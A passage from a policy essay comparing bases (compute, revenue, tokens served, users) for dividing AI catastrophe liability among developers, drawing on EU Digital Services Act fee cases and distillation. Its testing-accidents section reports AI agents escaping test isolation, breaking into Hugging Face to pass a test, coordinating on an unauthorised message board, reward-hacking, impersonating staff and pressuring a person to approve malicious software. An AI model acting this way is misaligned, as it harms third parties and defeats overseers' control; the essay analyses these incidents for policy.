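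A research base would also charge developers for safety research unless the scheme exempted it. If two developers each spend $10 billion on research and one devotes $1 billion of that to safety, an exemption lowers that developer's share of liability from 50% to 47.4%. Separating safety work from other research would be as hard for auditors as it would be under a compute base.

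## Measure tokens served and numbers of users

Usage could mean either the amount of text that models process or the number of people who use them. Unlike revenue, both measures include free chatbots, and neither falls when a developer cuts its prices.

### What a token is

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* describes tokens as the smallest units that a language model processes, similar to word fragments or syllables. Software called a tokeniser splits text into these units, and each developer can use its own. If two developers process identical documents, one tokeniser might produce 1,300 tokens per thousand words and the other 1,600. The second developer would pay 55% of a loss that they should split equally, and it could lower its share by switching to a tokeniser with longer fragments. A regulator could prevent this by running samples of every developer's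 text through the same tokeniser, or by counting characters.

Repeated text makes a bigger difference. Take a 5,000-token chat in which a user sends ten messages of 100 tokens each and gets ten replies of 400 tokens each. The model processes the full conversation so far each time it replies, so by the end it has processed 23,500 tokens of input and generated 4,000 tokens of output, or 27,500 in total. Developers often save ("cache") the processing of earlier text to avoid repeating it. If one firm counts cached text and another leaves it out, the same chat could count as 27,500 tokens or 5,000.

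Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may see little of it. A 300-token answer might follow 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Developers convert images and audio into tokens too, but their conversion rules vary.

A liability scheme should probably count each piece of new input once and count all output, including hidden reasoning, because much of the work on a difficult task happens during that reasoning.

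### What the published figures include

Google's totals are the largest here. In July 2025 it announced that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month. In its *Q3 earnings call* that autumn, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the figure at over 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion). By May 2026 it was over 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

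These totals cover Google's own products and requests that other companies' software sends to its models through an application programming interface (API). Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, quotes Google's separate figure for direct API use, which rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to over 10 billion in the last quarter of 2025. He converts the higher rate to 430 trillion tokens and calls this an annualised figure, but it is the total for one month. OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute.

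| Company and date | Tokens a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, autumn 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion | All its products and its API |
| Google, third quarter of 2025 | About 300 trillion | Direct API use only |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | About 260 trillion | API only, without ChatGPT |
| Google, fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 430 trillion | Direct API use only |
| Google, May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion | Consumer and developer products |

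If Google and OpenAI had split a $100 billion loss in autumn 2025 in proportion to the largest token count each had announced, OpenAI would have paid about $17 billion. If they had counted only API tokens, it would have paid about $46 billion. Neither method includes use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's best-known product.

Microsoft's figure is even harder to compare. Tunguz reports that over 250 of its customers were on course to process more than a trillion tokens each in a year. Together, those customers would process at least 250 trillion tokens a year, but the figure doesn't give a total for the company.

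The Decoder argues that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort rather than real use. Google can add an AI summary to search results without being asked, which supports this view. A scheme that counted these summaries would charge Google heavily for a feature that gives attackers very little help.

### A token can be harmless or dangerous

The argument for counting tokens is that every request is another chance for someone to misuse a model, or for the model to malfunction.

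But tokens vary greatly in how dangerous they are, unlike DES pills of the same strength. The 10,000 break-in attempts in the earlier example use a million tokens each, or 10 billion in total. Google's products process that many in about eight seconds at the rate reported in May. A billion routine search summaries of 300 tokens each would give nobody access to a computer system, but they would add thirty times as much to the base as the attack.

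PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) describes proposals to tax AI computing to offset job losses, including a version that would charge businesses and consumers for the tokens they use. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that taxing computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Apportioning liability by tokens served would similarly discourage much harmless work.

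Counting tokens could also penalise safeguards. Suppose the firm with 40 of the scheme's 100 units has a second model check everything its first model reads and writes. The firm's count could double to 80 units out of 140, raising its expected charge from $400 million a year to about $571 million. The scheme should leave out tokens that a developer uses only to monitor its models.

A narrower base would count only tasks in which a model can run code or operate other software. This would leave out most search summaries and casual chats but include agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) that have access to a company's network. It would still treat an agent that books meeting rooms the same as one that manages a power grid. Auditors would also need reliable records of which tools each model could use.

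Another refinement is to weight each token by the FLOP used to process it. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 50 times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion, so each of its tokens would count about 50 times as much. Weighting would also make differences between tokenisers matter less, but it would bring back the problem of uneven efficiency that affects training compute.

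### Capability that depends on use

The strongest reason to count usage is that a model's capability increasingly depends on how much computation is used to run it, a process called inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences depend heavily on where the extra inference takes place.

If computation happens mostly when customers use a model, then a user who can pay for more of it gets a more capable system. Ord expects this to undermine rules that use training compute thresholds, since the training total no longer indicates what a model can do. A token base would capture some of the computation that a training base misses.

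Ord thinks the effects are less clear if developers instead use the extra inference inside the laboratory, for instance to generate solutions from which the next model learns. This might have effects like those of a return to larger training runs, or it might allow models to improve their successors in repeated rounds. A measure of cumulative compute could include this internal inference, which a count of customers' tokens would miss.

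Even in the first case, a firm's total doesn't show how its customers spread their tokens. A thousand people who each use 10,000 tokens to plan a holiday add as much to the base as one person who uses 10 million on a single task, but only that one person gets the benefit of a very long attempt. The scheme could give long tasks more weight, but the right weight would be hard to choose. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* that developers tend to plot performance against computation on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal improvement takes several times as much computation as the one before, so a task with ten times the tokens may not be nearly ten times as dangerous.

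### Internal use and other companies' servers

Published token figures mostly cover products, so a base built from them would probably omit much of the internal use by a developer's staff and research agents. The omission could be large. Anthropic, for example, spends most of its compute budget on work other than serving customers. The scheme should also count internal use, including tests, because accidents can happen during tests too. Developers have the records to do this, though they would have to separate monitoring from other uses.

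Companies other than the developer can serve an open-weight model, so the scheme needs a rule for assigning those tokens. Say a developer serves 10 units of tokens from its own open-weight model, while cloud companies serve another 30. If the scheme assigns tokens to whoever runs the model, the developer's share is based on only 10 units, and it can reduce that number by sending its customers to the cloud companies. Assigning all 40 to the developer removes that incentive, but the cloud companies would have to report how many tokens they serve.

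Nobody would report the tokens from copies of a model that people run on their own chips. Ord expects open-weight models to matter less if capability comes to depend on heavy inference, because few people who download a model will be able to afford to run it at full strength. In that case, more of the dangerous use might go through cloud companies that keep records. A government or a rich criminal group could still buy its own chips, so use by some of the most capable attackers would still go unreported.

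### Count people, accounts or companies

Developers count users over different periods, which makes their totals hard to compare, even though users seem simpler to count than tokens. In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google reported over 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Splitting a loss in proportion to those two numbers would charge OpenAI 55%. But ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher than its weekly one, because someone who opens it once a month is missing from most weekly counts. If the monthly total was 1.1 billion, OpenAI's share on a monthly basis would have been 63%.

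Either number may count the same person more than once, since one person may have a work account, a private account and a phone on which they use the chatbot without logging in. Companies also differ in whom they include. Adobe's *EU Monthly Active Users* (2026) starts from weekly snapshots of logged-in members who have used a product. That avoids counting the same member's phone and laptop separately but leaves out anyone who hasn't logged in.

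Business customers cause larger errors in user counts. A bank might build a chatbot on a developer's model and offer it to 20 million people, while the developer sees a single account. Another customer might have one employee who runs 10,000 agents. Microsoft's 250 largest AI customers, which each used over a trillion tokens, could appear in a count of accounts as 250 users.

User numbers are also a poor measure of danger. A catastrophe might need only one attacker among hundreds of millions of users, so a developer that banned every attacker it could find would hardly change its share of the liability.

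### How the EU charges by users

Since 2023, the European Union has used monthly user counts to divide the cost of supervising large online services among technology companies. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about 10% of its population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, supervises them and charges them an annual fee to cover the cost.

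The fee rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, first divide the estimated cost among the services according to how many days each was subject to the regime, then adjust each amount in proportion to the service's users. A service with 150 million users therefore starts with three times the bill of one with 50 million. The Act also caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so the fee depends partly on profit or loss, as UNN's *Meta and TikTok achieved a review of EU supervisory fees in court* notes. A company with huge losses, such as OpenAI, might owe nothing however many people used its service.

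For the first fees, in 2023, the Commission did not rely on the companies' own user counts, because the companies had used different methods and some claimed that their figures were confidential. Instead, it took estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued the Commission over their fees.

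TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures companies had reported, and that it had no legal authority to invent a second way of counting users. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected the first argument. It held that the Commission could use outside data and that a common method was a reasonable way to treat companies equally. It also observed that the fee depends on each service's number of users relative to the others, not on the absolute numbers. The same applies to any apportionment base. If every firm's count is 20% too high, nobody's share changes, but if only one firm's count is too high, that firm pays too much.

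The judges agreed with TikTok's second argument. They held that counting users was an "essential and indispensable element" of setting the fee, so the Commission had to put the method in a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting this kind of general rule, and the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can object before it takes effect. The Commission avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to each decision. It replied that it might have to update a detailed method every year, but the court didn't accept this as a reason to leave the details out.

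The court annulled the Commission's 2023 fee decision for TikTok and, in a parallel case, the one for Meta. It kept both in effect temporarily, so the Commission didn't have to refund the fees immediately. A Commission spokesperson called the necessary change "purely formal". Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, were less sure that the rulings had settled much. The court had approved the use of outside data in principle, but it hadn't examined TikTok's complaint that the method discriminated between platforms.

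### Who counts as a user

A week before the fee judgments, the same court decided whether the online fashion shop Zalando had enough users to face the extra duties. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' listings made it an online platform under the Act. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando put the relevant number at around 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales (Euronews, 2025).

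The court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million visitors because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen other sellers' listings. Seeing one such listing was enough to make someone an active recipient. According to Courthouse News, the judges observed that shoppers often couldn't tell who was selling an item until they reached the checkout. The result resembles Washington's rule for DES makers with poor records.

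Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* describes how much discretion companies still have in counting users. Companies must avoid counting the same person twice, if they can do so without tracking people, and must exclude bots where possible. They may count only visits that last a minimum time, which can range from 3 to 45 seconds depending on the service. The court accepted that some companies might overestimate their number of users, because the figure was needed only to determine whether they were above the threshold.

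That tolerance would be a serious mistake in an apportionment scheme. If the other firms had 300 million users between them, a firm with Zalando's two figures would owe either 9% or 22% of the loss, depending on which was used. On a $100 billion loss, the difference is about $12.6 billion.

### What followed in 2026

The court gave the Commission up to 12 months to fix the method, counted from the day the Meta and TikTok judgments become final, not from the judgments themselves as Garot says. The Commission appealed against both judgments in November 2025, which has postponed that day.

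Companies have continued to sue in the meantime. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fees charged in 2025 at €54.8 million and lists eleven pending cases about fees from 2023 to 2025, although every company had paid on time. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that in the newest challenges, Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat dispute both the user figures and how the Commission calculates profits. AI developers dividing a $100 billion loss would have well over a thousand times as much money at stake.

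On 31 August, the Commission made ChatGPT subject to the extra duties as a very large online search engine, relying on OpenAI's declaration that it exceeded the threshold. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the number at about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, averaged over the six months to the end of March. That figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Dividing liability by the search figure would therefore leave out much of ChatGPT's use.

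In October, the General Court ruled in a case about Stripchat's user count. The site had reported about 31 million monthly users in 2023, while the Commission counted about 62 million. Almost all of the gap arose because Stripchat had subtracted 49% of its visitors, matching the share of visits that ended after a single page. The Commission objected that the starting figure already excluded most such visitors, and the court accepted that the Commission could refuse the deduction. Stripchat later revised its figure to about 37 million, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). By 10 November, the Commission still hadn't adopted a delegated act on how to count users.

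### Fix the method before the loss

A statute that apportions liability by tokens or users should define how to count them, or require a regulator to do so through a formal rule before any loss occurs. For tokens, the definition should specify how to treat different tokenisers, cached text, hidden reasoning and monitoring. For users, it should specify the period, how to remove duplicates, and whether a business customer counts as one user or as everyone it serves. Either definition should state which figure applies when a firm has no reliable records.

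Technology will change, so the regulator should be able to revise the method each year, but a revision should apply only to losses that occur after it. Otherwise, firms would lobby over the definition of a token or a user after a catastrophe, when each could calculate exactly how much a change would save it.

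## Check each base against evidence of where danger arises

A regulator could count tokens or FLOP perfectly and still divide a loss badly, because the count may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. That danger depends on what the model can do (its capability), how many people use it and how many computers it can act on (its reach), and how well its safeguards prevent harm. A model that only its developer's staff can run can still act on many computers if it can get onto the internet.

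These components multiply together. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use a model that, without safeguards, would give one in ten of them a working attack. If its safeguards block 99% of attempts, one attack succeeds on average, and if they block 90%, ten succeed. The developer's training compute, revenue and usage could be the same in both cases, although the danger is ten times as great in the second.

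Broadly, the two compute measures reflect capability, while revenue, tokens served and active users reflect reach. None of the five bases measures safeguards.

### How closely compute follows capability

To compare models, Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests ("benchmarks") into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this that assumes nothing about how capability grows with training compute, so comparing the resulting scores with compute is not circular.

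Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Newer models also benefit from better methods, so some of the correlation with compute may just reflect when models were released. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

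Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these effects. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among models from major developers. These percentages are a rough stand-in for the R² that Jacobsen and colleagues would use to judge an imperfect tax, with test scores in place of harm.

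The same paper attributes 80–90% of the performance of the very best models to their compute, but this figure overstates the support for a compute base because it largely reflects growth over time. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which explains most of why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023. A liability scheme would compare developers operating at the same time, whose compute differs far less, so differences in their methods matter more.

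Dividing a loss by FLOP also treats a model with ten times the compute as ten times as dangerous. In the results of Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The tenfold charge could still be right, because nobody has measured how danger grows with capability, and a small gain might increase it greatly, for instance by letting a model finish an attack that it used to fail partway through.

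Individual models can fall far from the trend. The table divides a $100 billion loss among four models in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of their training FLOP.

| Model | Training FLOP | Capability index | Bill by FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | $52.5 billion |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 | $39.9 billion |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | $6.9 billion |
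| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | $0.6 billion |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the least capable of the four, yet its bill is almost six times GPT-5's. The other three models' margins of error overlap, so they may be about equally capable, but Grok 4's bill is 86 times Kimi K2.5's. Epoch calls its FLOP estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even if GPT-5's true total were three times Epoch's estimate, GPT-4.5 would still have used nearly twice as much compute.

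Discounting older compute for average efficiency gains wouldn't solve this either. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, GPT-4.5's total would shrink by only about a third between its release and GPT-5's.

### Why GPT-5 needed less compute

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. From about September 2024, developers found ways to improve models much more in the later stages of training, and Epoch estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

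In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get an equally capable model by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. Its model compute would fall by nearly 90%.

By contrast, OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is some evidence for cumulative compute, but it comes from one firm. Mertens and colleagues studied individual models, so their results can't show whether a firm's total compute predicts its models' capability any better.

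Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. But Epoch's data don't include training compute for leading closed models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't check whether compute has become a better guide to where danger arises.

The capability index itself is a poor base for dividing losses because its scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores means nothing. Splitting a loss among the four models in the table in proportion to their scores would give each a share of between 23% and 26%. The scale has no natural zero, so subtracting 130 from every score first would be equally valid, but it would cut GPT-4.5's share to about 12%. Charging developers more for higher scores would also give some of them a reason to make their models do badly on benchmarks, whereas they now have a reason to train them to do well.

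### A biological model and other specialists

General measures work worst for a model that is very good at one dangerous thing. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. When they repeated the analysis with a difficult mathematics test, the figure was 186 times. They suggest this may be because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Developers can do the same for hacking or biology, so the spread in those fields could be just as wide.

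Suppose a laboratory trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion units of DNA sequence, and the model can help an expert design a more dangerous virus. The formula for dense models puts its training compute at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's S.B. 53. If the laboratory and GPT-4.5's developer split a $100 billion loss in proportion to training FLOP, the laboratory would pay about $79 million. If the laboratory gave the model away to a few hundred researchers, its share would be zero by revenue and close to zero by number of users.

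The capability index wouldn't reliably catch this model either. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their field. For computer security, it publishes a separate index that includes tests the general one leaves out. A liability scheme would need a similar index for biology, based on what a laboratory could do with a model rather than on the model's size.

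### Open-weight models catch up within months

Open-weight models weaken the link between danger and the three usage and revenue bases. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The lag was six months under a stricter definition of catching up. Epoch thinks both figures may understate the gap, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

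In computer security, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the leading open-weight model in that field. Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

If an attacker ran the model on rented chips, that $1,000 would go to the chips' owner, and Z.ai would owe something for the model only if liability were apportioned by training compute. The lag also gives the rest of the industry a few months to prepare for each new capability, but none of the three bases changes when those months end.

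### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for ways to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate, says about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had no permission to create.

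The company had no customers for this model, so the model brought in no revenue and no active users. A base that counted compute only for released models would have left it out too. Cumulative compute would have included its training, where the trouble began. Agents started leaving messages for one another during training runs in May, two months before the break-in.

But the break-in itself happened during an evaluation. The European Commission lets developers leave purely diagnostic evaluations out of their training compute, and a liability scheme that copied this exemption would not count the activity that did the harm. Limiting the exemption to tests on properly isolated computers might not solve this, because OpenAI had checked its isolation beforehand and the agents still found previously unknown flaws in it.

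A token base that counted internal use would include the evaluation's tokens, but they would barely affect OpenAI's share. If each of the 1,200 agents had processed 10 million tokens, the total would have been 12 billion, which Google's products process in about ten seconds.

This was one of several such incidents. Anthropic has said that Claude hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The Next Web counted at least four cases within a month in which agents from OpenAI or Anthropic went beyond the limits of a test.

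Some of the tests took place outside the developer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident on 29 July during a security evaluation with the company Irregular. In October, agents in an alignment evaluation with another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data, as Epoch AI's *Publications* notes. If an outside tester uses a model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer's count of tokens served includes the test, but it might leave out the same test run inside the firm, even though the danger is similar.

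An outside test also raises the question of whether the developer or the tester should pay. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests that courts could apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite. The company that hosts a model and the one that uses it could then be jointly and severally liable, but they would still need a way to divide the damages between them.

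### Misuse by customers

Usage is a better guide when a customer causes the harm deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into American government systems, as Porcaro recalls. Their use could count toward both tokens served and active users, and toward revenue if they paid.

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models with identical safeguards, but one has ten times as many users. If one user in ten million is an attacker, the larger developer probably has ten times as many attackers. Apportioning a loss by number of users would then match the danger, while apportioning it by training compute would charge both developers equally. But if one developer's safeguards were weaker and attackers moved to its model, user numbers would understate its danger, because the few attackers who moved would barely raise its share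 of the loss.

Usage is a suitable base for liability when someone misuses a hosted model, and cumulative compute is suitable for accidents inside a laboratory. A statute could use a different base for each, but firms can't know in advance which kind of catastrophe will happen. The statute would also need a rule for mixed cases, such as an attacker stealing a model from a laboratory that has no customers.

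Investigators will probably be able to identify the model involved in a laboratory accident, so the base would matter mainly if the developer couldn't pay. After deliberate misuse, they may not know which model was involved.

### Models of similar size can behave very differently

OpenAI's investigation is the clearest evidence that FLOP can't measure safeguards. OpenAI's products include instructions and software controls that make harmful behaviour less likely, but the company had not applied them during the July tests. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model tries to break into the computers around it. Adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate of these attempts more than a hundredfold.

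The model's training compute was the same with or without the safeguards, so a compute base would have charged OpenAI the same amount. The evaluation does not show that such safeguards make a catastrophe a hundred times less likely, because OpenAI designed it itself, after the event, and it covers one kind of behaviour in one kind of test. But even if safeguards only halved a firm's danger, a base that ignored them would charge a careful firm twice as much per unit of danger as a careless rival of the same size.

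Training can also make models of similar size behave differently. The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part but played a smaller role. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat during the tests.

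The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared models from different developers. In one July evaluation, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Constellation Research reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them, although the evaluation also included GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that, in the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software.

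These counts don't prove that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous product. One model may have had more attempts than the other, and neither developer has published its training compute, so we can't compare the models' size. UK AISI urged caution because of how it had designed the evaluation. The configurations it tested weren't commercially available, and it found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

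Developers already treat some models as riskier than others. Since the incident, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. These rules depend on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. But OpenAI sets and applies them itself, and if a firm's share of a loss depended on how it classified its models, it would have a reason to classify them as less capable.

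A firm's response to warnings also matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board in late May. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

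In response, OpenAI paused some training, which would have reduced its cumulative compute and so its share of liability. It also devoted much more compute to monitoring, which could increase its share if the scheme counted all compute that didn't serve customers.

### Why the incidents can't set the weights

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can estimate from past losses how much weight to give capability, reach or safeguards. The July break-in exposed some private data but caused far less than $100 billion of damage. The causes of small accidents may also differ from the causes of large ones, so a few agents cheating on a test could be a poor guide to the danger from a government that has stolen a model.

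The disclosed incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because we know only about those that somebody noticed and reported. According to Porcaro, OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible for the break-in until nearly a week later. A developer with worse monitoring might never have found out.

Even the outside investigation depended heavily on OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. That period excluded the first messages in May.

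If a regulator raised a firm's share for every incident it disclosed, the firms that investigated most thoroughly could pay the most. Incident reports are more useful for showing which activities a base leaves out.

### How the five bases compare

The ratings below are judgments based on this evidence, not statistical estimates. "Reach" assumes that a scheme counts usage by the developer's own staff and agents only if its rules expressly include it.

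| Base | Capability | Reach | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model compute | Partly, but misses efficient and specialised models | No | No |
| Cumulative compute | Partly, and includes experiments and unreleased models | Very little | No, though pausing training lowers it |
| Revenue | Weakly, since better models can sell for more | Partly, through paying customers | Barely, if the firm turns dangerous customers away |
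| Tokens served | Weakly, since long reasoning can improve results | Better than the others for hosted models, but misses private copies | No, and monitoring can raise it |
| Active users | No | Partly, but misses how much each person or agent does | Barely, if the firm bans attackers |

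## Count the compute behind distilled models

A developer can build a very capable model with little training compute by distillation, which means training the model (the student) on the outputs of one that somebody else trained (the teacher). For example, the developer might have the teacher solve a million coding problems, then train the student to produce similar solutions. The student gains some of the teacher's ability, but the compute that produced that ability appears only in the teacher's total.

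Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, since laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Cumulative compute handles this case well because the firm's total includes both models, but model compute can leave out the teacher. If a laboratory trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it in-house and sells a student trained with 5 × 10²⁵, a base that counts only the released model misses 91% of the training compute.

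### What DeepSeek-V3's reported cost left out

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, put the model's direct development cost at less than $6 million. By their account, V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and the $6 million did not include training R1. DeepSeek had not reported what R1 cost. (CSIS's $6 million figure for R1 itself probably confuses the two models.)

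Adding all of R1's training compute to V3's would count some pre-training twice, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's pre-trained base. V3's teacher was presumably an earlier model in the R1 series. Counting each of the firm's training runs once avoids having to work out which model taught which.

### When another firm trained the teacher

Counting cumulative compute doesn't help apportion liability if another firm owns the teacher model. Suppose two firms must divide a $100 billion loss. One trained a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other used the teacher's outputs to train a student with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

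| Compute counted for the student's firm | Its total | Its share | Its bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own only | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9.1% | $9.1 billion |
| Its own plus a fifth of the teacher's | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 23.1% | $23.1 billion |
| Its own plus all of the teacher's | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 52.4% | $52.4 billion |

The best choice depends on how much of the teacher's dangerous ability the student inherited. If the student is almost as good at attacking computer networks, the two models are about equally dangerous and 9.1% is far too low, but if it only learned to write clearer summaries, 52.4% is far too high. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A student without those safeguards could be more dangerous than its teacher.

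An accountant might object that the last two rows count some of the teacher's compute twice, once for each firm. This double counting also affects firms that had nothing to do with the distillation, such as a hypothetical third firm that trained its own model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Method | Teacher's firm | Student's firm | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute only | 47.6% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
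| Add all of the teacher's compute to the student's | 32.3% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Move a fifth of the teacher's compute to the student's | 38.1% | 14.3% | 47.6% |

Copying a dangerous model creates more danger with very little new compute, so the third firm gets no real windfall when double counting lowers its share by about 15 percentage points. Suppose the teacher and the third firm's model each add 0.5% to the annual chance of a $100 billion loss. Without the student, each developer expects to pay $500 million a year. An equally dangerous student raises the industry's expected annual loss from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If the scheme counts only each firm's own compute, the two older firms each expect to pay $714 million, and the student's firm expects to pay just $71 million. If the scheme adds all the teacher's compute to the student's, the older firms each expect to pay about $484 million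 and the student's firm $532 million, so each firm pays for roughly the danger it created.

Moving compute from the teacher's firm to the student's avoids double counting, but it gives the teacher's firm a discount even though its own model is as dangerous as before. It is therefore better to add the teacher's compute to the student's total without subtracting it from the teacher's. The scheme would need a limit for students with several teachers, because the teachers' abilities overlap. Without a limit, a student with three teachers of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would have a total of 1.55 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times that of any one teacher. Counting only the largest teacher would prevent this.

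### Access sold, weights published or outputs copied

If a developer sells access to its model knowing that the buyer will train on the outputs, both firms have chosen to create the student model. The inherited compute should count toward the buyer's share because the buyer decides what to build. The seller could set a price that reflects the danger, or refuse the sale, so it would be reasonable for the seller to cover part of any bill the buyer can't pay.

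Casper and colleagues would count the queries that a developer buys from an outside provider, but they don't propose adding the provider's own training compute. The queries alone would barely change the student's total. Generating a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would raise the student's share in the two-firm example from 9.1% to 9.2%.

They would exempt models and data that a developer gets for free from others. It is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and its capabilities are already available to anyone. They suggest still counting anything the same developer published shortly beforehand (within six months, for example), since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model to keep its compute out of the count.

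The exemption makes sense for liability if the student adds little to what attackers could already do with the published teacher. The compute used to train the teacher would still count toward the share of the firm that released the teacher. But if the teacher needs a rack of expensive chips and the student runs on a laptop, far more attackers could use the student. Some of the teacher's compute should then count toward the student developer's share, even though the teacher was free.

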